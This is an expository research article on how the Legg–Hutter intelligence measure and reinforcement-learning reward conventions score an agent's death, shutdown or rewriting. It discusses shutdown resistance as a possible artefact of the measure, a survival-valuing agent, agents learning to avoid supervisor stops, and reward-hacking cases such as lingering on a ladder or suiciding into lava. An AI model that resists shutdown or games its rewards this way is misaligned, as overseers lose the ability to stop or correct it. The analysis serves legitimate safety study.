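# How formal measures of intelligence treat an agent's own destruction or shutdown

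## What is a formal measure of intelligence, and where does death enter it?

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical rule that gives an agent a numerical score for how well it performs. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person, since the score depends only on the signals the agent receives and sends. Researchers in artificial intelligence want such rules because tests built for humans work poorly on machines that have different senses and do different kinds of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

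Some of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected mention survival. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and the engineer Kevin Warwick of the mental ability to sustain successful life. Legg and Hutter left survival out of their own definition. They remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring. Yet Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list self-preservation among the many aspects of intelligence, alongside planning, vision and motor skills. According to the slides, the definition need not mention learning and understanding, because an agent needs them to succeed across many environments. If self-preservation is part of intelligence on this account, it presumably enters the same way, through its effect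 on the agent's score.

### Actions, percepts and value

The formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards. On each turn, the agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back a percept made up of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The environment includes everything outside the agent, even the goal, because whoever writes the environment decides what earns reward. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities of actions.

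Legg and Hutter illustrate the exchange with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. Fair coins land with exactly one head half the time, so the policy of always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing at random earns 33 cents.

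To compare policies over a longer run one adds up the rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total:

V = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Over three rounds of the coin game with γ = 0.9, always guessing one is worth 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355 dollars, and guessing at random is worth about 0.90.

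The discount factor γ also determines how much dying reduces the value of an agent's future rewards. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. In an endless run with that discount factor, the steps after the hundredth carry about 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so a death at step 100 hardly changes the value at the start. With γ = 0.999, the same death loses the agent about 90 per cent of the weight.

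Suppose the coin game stops for good after the first round. The formula still needs values for the second and third rounds. These usually come from an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 at every step. The player's value then drops from 1.355 to 0.50. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The paper proves that a policy has the same value whether the percepts stop or an absorbing state with zero reward takes over. A measure with no stated rule for death therefore still assigns it zero reward, because leaving terms out of a sum has the same effect as setting them to zero. Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best possible if they range from −1 to 0.

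### Averaging over environments

A single game tests only a narrow skill, so a measure of general ability has to combine the values an agent achieves in many environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights will not work. They give simpler environments more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

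The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while nearly all random strings of that length need a program about as long as the string itself. The Legg–Hutter measure is the sum of an agent's values across environments, with each environment weighted by 2 to the power of minus its K. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits gets roughly a millionth. No program can compute K in general, so the measure is a definition and cannot be run as a test. Switching to another reference machine changes every K by at most a constant, but this can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

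Under this weighting, a policy can lead to the agent's death in some environments and still have the highest score overall. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the most intelligent answer, given what the player knows, although a dim player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. On any ordinary reference machine, a game that pays for every yes has a shorter description than one that pays for twelve and then kills the player. The simpler game therefore gets more weight, so the average favours a player who keeps answering yes.

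AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised before the measure existed, has the highest score of any agent. It considers all computable environments at once. It gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity and adjusts the weights according to how well each environment predicted the percepts so far. It then finds the course of action with the greatest expected reward under the resulting mixture and takes the first step. AIXI ranks highest because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around it. Nobody can build AIXI because the calculation is uncomputable. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

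In this construction, the agent is separate from its environment. Its policy is a mathematical function that no event in the environment can damage, so death can only mean that the exchange of signals stops. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a different measure for embedded agents, which the environment computes and can modify.

### Destruction, shutdown, incapacitation and rewriting

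Talk of an agent's "end" can refer to four different events, and a measure need not treat them alike.

When an agent is destroyed, its machinery or program perishes and its exchange with the environment stops. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) deliberately leave the term "destruction" undefined. They offer two possible definitions to readers who want one: all future rewards are 0, or future percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Both have counterexamples. An agent might arrange for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere after the original machine starts receiving blank observations and no reward, and on some theories of personal identity that agent has survived. For readers who doubt that a formal definition exists, Cohen and colleagues suggest treating a particular human being as a probability distribution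 over answers. An agent then counts as destroyed after any history for which this person would agree, with probability above 0.9, that it seems to have been destroyed.

Shutdown is a death, or a lasting halt, that the people in charge of the agent cause on purpose. The agent stops receiving percepts, just as it does when it is destroyed. A score that depends only on rewards is therefore the same for a robot that its operator retires and a robot that falls off a cliff, unless the designer attaches a separate reward to one of the two. But an agent that is paused for a week and then resumes loses nothing if steps count exchanges rather than seconds and the environment waits.

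An incapacitated agent still runs and receives percepts, but its actions have no effect. It may still get an excellent score. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. An agent whose actions cannot affect even its observations could stay there forever with a perfect score, yet it would count as destroyed if destruction means that percepts no longer depend on actions. Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitated" more narrowly, for an agent that has lost the ability to bring about its own destruction. They reason that in the real world a capable agent would lose that ability only through a drastic loss of power, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm.

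An agent's program can also be rewritten while its exchange of actions and percepts with the environment continues. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a case where the environment can replace an agent's code with that of a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action. Because percepts and actions continue, this is not death by the definition of Martin and colleagues. If a measure scores the stream of rewards, the replacement is only a change of behaviour, and a better program would raise the score, but if it scores the original program, the replacement is as final as destruction. How an agent responds to the prospect of being rewritten depends on its design. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the option to rewrite itself is harmless only for an agent that foresees the consequences of the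 change and judges them by its present goals, not by those it would have afterwards.

### Lost score, avoidance and the wish to survive

Three claims about death and intelligence are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent's score falls when the agent dies. The second is that the highest-scoring policy avoids death. The third is that the agent values its survival for its own sake. An agent that doesn't value survival in this way can still avoid death because staying active serves some other goal, which is known as instrumental self-preservation.

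Adding a lever to the three-round coin game shows how these claims differ. In the first round, the player may pull the lever instead of guessing. Pulling it gives an immediate reward and then erases the player, after which the absorbing state gives zero reward.

Suppose the lever pays 2 dollars. Pulling it is worth 2.00 and playing on is worth 1.355, so the best policy is to pull it. Erasure still lowers the player's score by 0.855, because taking the 2 dollars and then playing the remaining two rounds would have been worth 2.855. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* is a thought experiment with the same structure. An agent is offered a reward larger than any other available if it makes itself permanently unable to act, apart from some default action, and an agent that maximises utility accepts.

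If the lever pays only 75 cents, the best policy is to refuse it and live on, because dying would end the player's income. The refusal doesn't show that the player wants to live. Suppose the absorbing state instead pays 50 cents a round, which is what the player would have earned anyway. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.605 dollars, and the best policy is to pull it, even though the player's goal has not changed.

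By contrast, Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent" that values survival for its own sake. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It refuses the lever on any of these terms.

| Terms of the lever | Value of playing on | Value of pulling | Reward-maximising player | Survival agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars, then nothing | 1.355 | 2.00 | pulls | refuses |
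| 75 cents, then nothing | 1.355 | 0.75 | refuses | refuses |
| 75 cents, then 50 cents a round | 1.355 | 1.605 | pulls | refuses |

On a measure that counts dollars, the survival agent does worse than the reward maximiser in two of the three cases, so putting survival first can make an agent less capable by that measure. In the middle row the two agents act identically, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which goal each one has. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can set its own reward signal to the maximum, and whose only danger is replacement by a simpleton that receives no reward. They argue that the optimal reward-seeker in that situation behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. Telling them apart would require changing what follows death, as the last row does.

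Read literally, a measure that counts death as lost score rates an agent that accepts shutdown as less intelligent, though the difference can be very small. Suppose two agents behave alike in every environment except one, where an operator decides after the first round of the coin game to switch the player off. One agent allows it and ends with 0.50, while the other prevents it and ends with 1.355. If the environment takes ten bits to describe, the compliant agent's overall score is lower by 0.855/1,024, or about 0.0008. This gap exists only because death gives zero reward while play gives more, and because this environment neither rewards compliance nor penalizes resistance. With other rewards, the gap could close or reverse. Martin and colleagues connect their analysis to what safety researchers call the shutdown problem, the worry that an intelligent agent's drive to preserve itself will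 give it an incentive to resist termination. If the more intelligent agent is by definition the one that keeps its score running, that incentive is part of what the measure rewards.

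## How does ordinary reinforcement learning score the end of an agent's run?

Some reinforcement learning tasks, such as keeping an industrial process stable, have no natural end. Others, such as a board game or a trip through a maze, are split into episodes, and the agent starts afresh after each one. The value formula adds up rewards over an endless future, so it applies directly to tasks with no natural end. Textbooks extend it to episodic tasks by adding an absorbing state with zero reward after the end of each episode.

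A reward of zero in the absorbing state is convenient because it leaves the episode's total unchanged, but the mathematics allows other values. If the absorbing state gives a reward of d at every step, entering it is worth d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.01 per step after the end is equivalent to a single penalty of 1 for ending.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) showed that a formula with no absorbing state can give the same scores. It lets the discount factor vary between transitions and sets it to 0 on the transition that ends the episode. Rewards after that transition are multiplied by 0, so the agent can go straight back to the start without the next episode's rewards counting towards the one that just ended.

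In White's example of a simulated taxi, the best policy depends on where the designer puts that zero. The taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them, with a penalty of 1 for nearly every step and a little more for turning. When White put the zero on the act of picking up the passenger, the best policy limited turns before the pickup but ignored the turns that would follow, and its total was −8. A factor of 0.1 in the same place gave a better total of −7.7. White then put the zero on the situation of being at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard, instead of on the act of picking them up. The best policy was now to drive off the platform and back onto it forever, because each return cancelled the penalties for the journey ahead.

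### Adding a constant to every reward

The importance of the zero becomes clear when a designer adds the same constant c to every reward. In an endless task, the value V of any policy becomes

V′ = V + c + γc + γ²c + … = V + c/(1 − γ)

Every policy gains the same amount, so their order stands. In a task that can end, only the rewards before the end go up, because the absorbing state still pays 0. A policy whose episode lasts T steps gains c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), which equals c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Since T can vary by chance, we take the average:

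V′ = V + cL, where L = E[(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)]

L is the policy's expected discounted length. For two policies A and B, the difference in value changes from V_A − V_B to

(V_A − V_B) + c(L_A − L_B)

Suppose B has the higher value but A keeps the run going longer. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step gives A the higher total value whenever c is greater than (V_B − V_A)/(L_A − L_B). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about constants that designers add to speed up learning, which can change the best policy when the agent can enter a terminal state.

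Suppose an agent can either end its run now or continue for exactly ten more steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, continuing is worth (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 6.51, if the reward is +1 per step, and about −6.51 if it is −1 per step.

| Reward per step while running | Reward per step after the end | Value of ending now | Value of ten more steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 6.51 | continue |
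| −1 | 0 | 0 | −6.51 | end now |
| −1 | −2 | −20 | −13.49 | continue |

Subtracting 2 from the first row's rewards while the agent is running (second row) reverses the preference. Subtracting 2 from the reward after the end as well (third row) puts continuing ahead by 6.51 again, as in the first row. The choice depends on how the reward for running compares with the reward for having stopped, which the usual convention fixes at 0. Martin and colleagues prove a related result for AIXI, which seeks or avoids death depending on the range of its rewards.

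Designers often use this effect deliberately. A reward of −1 per step trains an agent to leave a maze quickly, and a reward of +1 per step trains it to keep a pole balanced on a cart. Both rewards work because the designer knows whether ending the run means success or failure.

Adding a constant to the rewards can also change what an agent learns for reasons unrelated to how its run ends. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that learning depends on the sign and size of rewards even when the best policy stays the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), the researchers added constants of ±1, ±3 and ±5 to the rewards of an agent that tunes a search algorithm. The negative constants all did better than the positive ones, which failed completely on problems larger than size 50. The paper treats this as an effect on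 exploration. If an agent's initial estimates are all zero and every action it has tried gave a negative reward, it will rate untried actions more highly. A change in behaviour after a shift in rewards is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about how an agent values the end of its run.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

The discount factor γ can also represent the probability that a run continues after each step. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but after each step its run ends for good with probability 1 − γ. It is sure to get the first reward, gets the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the ordinary discounted value. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) states this equivalence as a lemma and credits it to a 1970 book by Derman.

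On this reading, the agent can expect to receive 1/(1 − γ) rewards before the end, which is 20 if γ is 0.95 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates the discount factor for a process that takes one step an hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, so γ is about 0.999998. Most commonly used discount factors would suit a much shorter-lived process.

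Reading γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step assumes that the risk is known and constant. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) examines an agent that is unsure of the risk. If the agent thinks a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent risk per step are equally likely, it puts its chance of surviving the first step at 0.945. Its estimate for each later step rises towards 0.99 as it survives, because survival is evidence for the lower risk, and no single γ can reproduce that rise.

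The reading also assumes that the agent's behaviour has no effect on the risk, which matters more for self-preservation. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant γ may be inaccurate where the ending depends on states or actions. It suits a random power cut, but not the risk of falling off a cliff, which depends on where the agent goes. If the ending arrives at the same rate whatever the agent does, the risk makes the agent prefer earlier rewards but gives it no reason to resist the ending.

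In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's probability of survival depends on its actions. Each later reward is multiplied by the chance of having survived every step before it, so if the rewards are positive, a risky action reduces the value of all the rewards that could follow. After a failure, the agent makes no further decisions in one version of the model, while in the other it keeps acting but its rewards no longer count toward its score.

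### Real endings and time limits

Programs that train agents often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, commonly 1,000 in simulated walking tasks, even if nothing has gone wrong. This gives the agent a greater variety of starting points. Practitioners call this kind of cut-off a truncation, and they call a real ending, such as a fall, a termination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most consequential detail in implementing these methods.

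Termination and truncation call for different calculations because most algorithms learn without waiting to see all future rewards. After each step, they move the estimated value of the current state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. After a termination there is no future to estimate, so the target is the reward alone. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that after a truncation the target should still include the estimated value of the next state, because the agent could have carried on from there.

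If an agent earns 1 at every step and could do so forever, its situation is worth 100 with γ = 0.99. When the time limit arrives, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that treats the limit as a termination uses a target of 1. If the agent doesn't observe the time remaining, the same situation sometimes has a target near 100 and sometimes 1, and the estimate settles somewhere in between.

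Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The corrected agent trained on episodes of 200 steps, yet learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same correction on other simulated bodies, especially the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Another remedy, in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), is to let episodes run past the limit until the discounted rewards left out are too small to matter. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, about 460 extra steps keep the sum of those rewards below 1.

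When the time limit is part of the task, the best policy can be reckless near the end. Pardo and colleagues describe a game in which the agent may stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and then jump. When they gave Hopper a limit of 300 steps and showed it the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall. The fall didn't lower its score because nothing after step 300 counted.

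An emergency stop by a human supervisor could count as either kind of ending. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use such stops to train simulated robots. Their method takes a policy that has already learned part of the task and trains it further, with a reward of −1 each time the supervisor stops it. Recording a stop as a termination disrupted this training. As a check, they set all the added rewards to 0 in a task where a spacecraft must land on the moon, so that the rewards gave no reason to change the policy. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They attribute this to the agent's loss of further rewards once an episode ends.

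Pronovost and colleagues record the stop as a truncation. The robot halts, but the calculation continues as though the robot had gone on from the next state, so only the explicit −1 penalty discourages stops. They want some avoidance, since a stop in their experiments normally means the robot was doing something wrong. But a supervisor may also stop a robot because the working day is over, and recording that stop as a termination could teach the robot to avoid something harmless. Researchers working on safe interruptibility study how far this kind of accounting can make an agent indifferent to shutdown.

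### Agents that linger and agents that leave early

Simulated walking tasks usually end when the body falls over, and designers often add a small reward for each step on which it stays upright. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat receives a reward of 0.2 for every step before its episode ends, and up to 0.8 more for moving at the right speed. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training robots from human movement, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

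These bonuses can also reward an agent for doing very little. Pardo and colleagues trained one version of Hopper without discounting or access to the clock, and it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. A small error can also reverse the incentive. *PhySA* (2026) moved its reward from one simulated humanoid to another, the Unitree G1, but kept the old rule that the body counted as standing only above 1.1 metres. The G1 stands 0.793 metres high by the same measure, so it never earned the bonus and lost 10 at every step. Correcting the threshold let it earn the bonus 94.1 per cent of the time. The smoother movement the method was meant to produce still didn't appear, so the error was not the only reason the method had failed on this robot.

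A preference for long or short runs can also come from rewards that no person wrote. In adversarial imitation learning, a second program, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a move is the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that the first favours staying alive and the second favours ending early, however good or bad the imitation is.

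They give a small example in which the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The first move earns about 0.3 and the second about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns a total of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns nothing for the backward move but collects the 0.3 twice, for a total of about 1.06. The detour therefore earns more than the behaviour the imitation reward is meant to reproduce.

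Kostrikov and colleagues then gave Hopper an untrained discriminator, which returned 0.5 for every move. The reward was now a fixed positive amount per step and carried no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions. On Hopper, then, a good part of what looks like successful imitation may come from the reward for staying up. The same form of reward failed completely with a robot arm whose task was to finish quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming it was 0, so that ending is attractive only where the expert's episodes end too. With this change, the arm learned the task.

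Agents have also lingered in video games. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded being near success as well as succeeding. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and, with it, the reward.

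The opposite failure occurs when continuing would bring more negative reward than positive. Kostrikov and colleagues observed it in AIRL, another imitation method, whose rewards can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's poor imitation from the expert's behavior, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert.

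Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) give a more detailed case in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They used PPO to train an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers, and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. After 10 billion steps of training, they recorded 10,000 episodes, 69.0 per cent of which ended with the agent walking into lava.

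The rewards can explain this. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses to starvation or combat, while lava ends the episode at once with no penalty. Late in an episode, few achievements remain, and a point of health lost now and recovered later is a net loss because the later reward is discounted. Just before the agent entered the lava, its estimate of future reward was negative in 71.8 per cent of cases, and its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2 per cent. Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did much better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

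Some of the lava deaths may still have been accidents. In more than a quarter of them, the agent's estimate of future reward was not negative, and a penalty for dying would discourage carelessness as well as escape. Each version of the agent also came from a single training run. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, shows that an agent can repeatedly end its episode early even when another policy would earn more reward. With the reward for falling into a pit raised to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs, although the best policy was still to walk to the goal, which was worth 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The pit was closer, and falling in ended the episode before the agent could discover the goal. In a world that small, a computer can calculate the best policy and compare it with what the agent learned. Crafter is much too large for that, so the case that its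 agent was escaping penalties rests on the reward rules and the agent's own estimates.

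## What does the Legg–Hutter measure do to the score of an agent that is destroyed?

A designer who dislikes how an agent treats the end of an episode can change the rewards for that task. The Legg–Hutter measure covers every computable task at once, so its treatment of death follows from the general conditions it places on environments. In full, an agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

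where the sum runs over all permitted environments. Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment:

V(π, μ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ] ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter allow an environment only if a computer can calculate its probabilities, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the expected total reward never exceeds 1 whatever the agent does. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so an agent's score also lies between 0 and 1.

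### A cap on reward instead of a discount

The formula contains no discount factor γ. Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed γ because it limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With γ = 0.95 the limit is about 20 steps, and for any limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also considered dividing the reward at step i by i², which would make an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, but chose to cap the total reward from each environment at one because this is simpler and needs no parameter. The environment's program determines when the agent receives that reward.

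The reward an agent loses by dying at a particular step therefore varies between environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 2^(−k) at step k whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates perfectly and dies after step 10 loses less than 0.001. Another environment might give no reward until step one million and then give 1 if the agent is still there to press a button, so an agent that dies at any earlier step loses everything. "One million" takes few bits to describe, so this environment can have appreciable weight in the score, whereas a discount factor of 0.999 would shrink its reward to practically nothing.

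Within any single environment, though, expected future reward must shrink towards zero over time, because an endless series of equal positive rewards would exceed the cap on total reward. The cap also rules out adding a constant to every reward, a change that in ordinary reinforcement learning can reverse an agent's preference between ending its run and continuing.

The cap looks artificial if the environment is the whole universe. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe does not assign rewards to particular agents, so a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards. The cap would then belong to that system. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* lists the cap among the features to improve and also suggests replacing rewards with utility functions.

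### Death as endless zero reward

In the 2007 measure, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to exactly 1 after every history, so another percept always comes and the interaction never formally ends. The measure can represent destruction only as a reward of 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does. Later work allows the probabilities to add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the "mainstream" view equates the missing probability with death, and proposes treating it as ignorance instead.

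The Legg–Hutter score is a property of a policy, not a running total for a particular machine. Destroying a robot doesn't change its policy's score, because the score already accounts for every death the policy would meet in every environment. Each environment also starts from the beginning, so an agent that dies in one still collects its rewards in all the others.

Since no reward is negative, cutting a history short can never raise an agent's value. If an environment is altered so that every reward after step n is 0, the agent's value falls by whatever it would have earned after step n. An accident or an operator that ends the run therefore lowers the value, or leaves it unchanged if the agent would have earned nothing more. An agent that ends its own run may still get a higher value than if it had continued, because an environment can reward the act that ends the run.

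### A toy measure with two environments

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, starts from the Legg–Hutter formula but replaces the uncomputable sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Two environments are enough to show how such a measure treats self-destruction.

Environment A takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. It gives a reward of 0.1 at each of the first ten steps, but gives no more reward if the agent switches itself off. Environment B takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent switches itself off at the first step, and 0 otherwise.

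| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never off | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always off at the first step | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Off after four steps | 0.4 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Off after ten steps | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Off at the first step in B, never in A | 1 | 1 | 0.156 |

The best policy has the agent destroy itself in B, and not doing so would lower its score by 1/32 of a point. "Never off" scores four times as much as "always off" only because A's description is two bits shorter. Switching off after the tenth step in A does not lower the score, because the agent has already collected all the reward available there.

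To earn 0.156, an agent has to tell A from B before it acts. Legg and Hutter let the environment send the first percept, so an agent can do this if A and B start with different observations. If they start with the same percept, no agent can tell them apart in time, and "never off" is the best policy. If B rewarded switching off at any step, an agent could still earn the full 0.156 when the first percepts were the same, by waiting one step and switching itself off if 0.1 did not arrive.

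### The thirteenth note

Legg and Hutter describe a game with twenty ten-dollar notes in which the questioner shoots a player who answers yes in the thirteenth round. They still call yes the intelligent answer. The formula shows when this judgment holds. Let each note be worth 0.05, so all twenty total 1. In a harmless version of the game, a player who always answers yes earns 1, and a player who answers no only in round 13 earns 0.95. In the deadly version, the player who always answers yes dies with twelve notes, worth 0.60, while the other still finishes with nineteen, worth 0.95.

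Answering yes in round 13 thus gains 0.05 in the harmless game and loses 0.35 in the deadly one, so it is the better policy if the harmless game has more than seven times the weight of the deadly one. If the deadly game's description is three bits longer, the harmless game has 2³ = 8 times the weight, and a program that singles out round 13 for a special outcome would normally need more than three extra bits.

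The required difference in length grows with how much the player could lose. If each note is worth 0.001 and the rest of the player's life is worth 0.98, answering *yes* gains 0.001 in the harmless game and loses 0.987 in the deadly one, so the deadly game's description has to be about ten bits longer for *yes* to be the better answer. But in another game, the questioner shoots anyone who answers *no* in round 13, and that game's description should be about as long as the first deadly game's. The two threats roughly cancel, so the choice may depend on the ten dollars after all.

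Legg and Hutter argue that using Occam's razor correctly can sometimes demonstrate intelligence better than succeeding does. Within the deadly game, an agent's value depends only on outcomes, so the dim player who misses the pattern gets the higher value. The clever player scores higher only in the sum over environments, which measures how well a way of choosing works across all the situations the player might be in. An agent's destruction in one environment is therefore weak evidence of low intelligence on this measure.

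This defence of the fatal answer depends on giving simpler games more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor as the motivation for their definition. If simplicity doesn't indicate which game the agent is playing, the formula gives no good reason to prefer the fatal answer, yes.

The weights also make complex dangers almost irrelevant to the score. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those of 100 bits or less determines almost the whole score. A trap in which one wrong action leads to zero reward forever is simple enough to affect the score. An environment that models a laboratory, its staff and their reasons for switching a machine off would need a far longer program, so what an agent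 does there would hardly affect its score.

### Rewards below zero

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extend the measure to rewards between −1 and 1, with expected totals in the same range. Zero reward forever is then no longer the worst possible outcome for an agent, and cutting a history short can raise its value. They illustrate the difference with slot machines. A player should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0.

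Alexander and Hutter's main result is that an agent's mirror image scores the negative of the agent's own score, provided the reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its mirror image. The mirror image of an environment sends the same observations with the opposite rewards. The mirror image of an agent behaves as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. A mirror agent in a mirror environment therefore earns exactly the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment. Since the two environments are equally complex, they carry equal weight, and the agents' total scores are also opposite. Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any reference machine into one that meets this condition by starting every program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards.

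An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. "Never off" and "always off" both ignore rewards, so both score 0 in the toy measure once it includes the mirror images of A and B. The keyword adds one bit to each program, so A and its mirror image now weigh 1/16 each, and B and its mirror image 1/64 each.

| Policy | A | Mirror of A | B | Mirror of B | Score |
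|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never off | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always off at the first step | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Off at the first step if the first observation is B's | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Off after one step if its reward was negative | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |

The policy in the third row had the best score when all rewards were positive. It now scores 0 because A and its mirror image send the same observations, and its actions don't depend on the rewards. The policy in the last row gets a positive score by quitting when the first reward is negative. On a symmetric machine, then, always staying alive regardless of reward scores the same as switching off at once, and an agent can do better only by responding to the rewards it receives.

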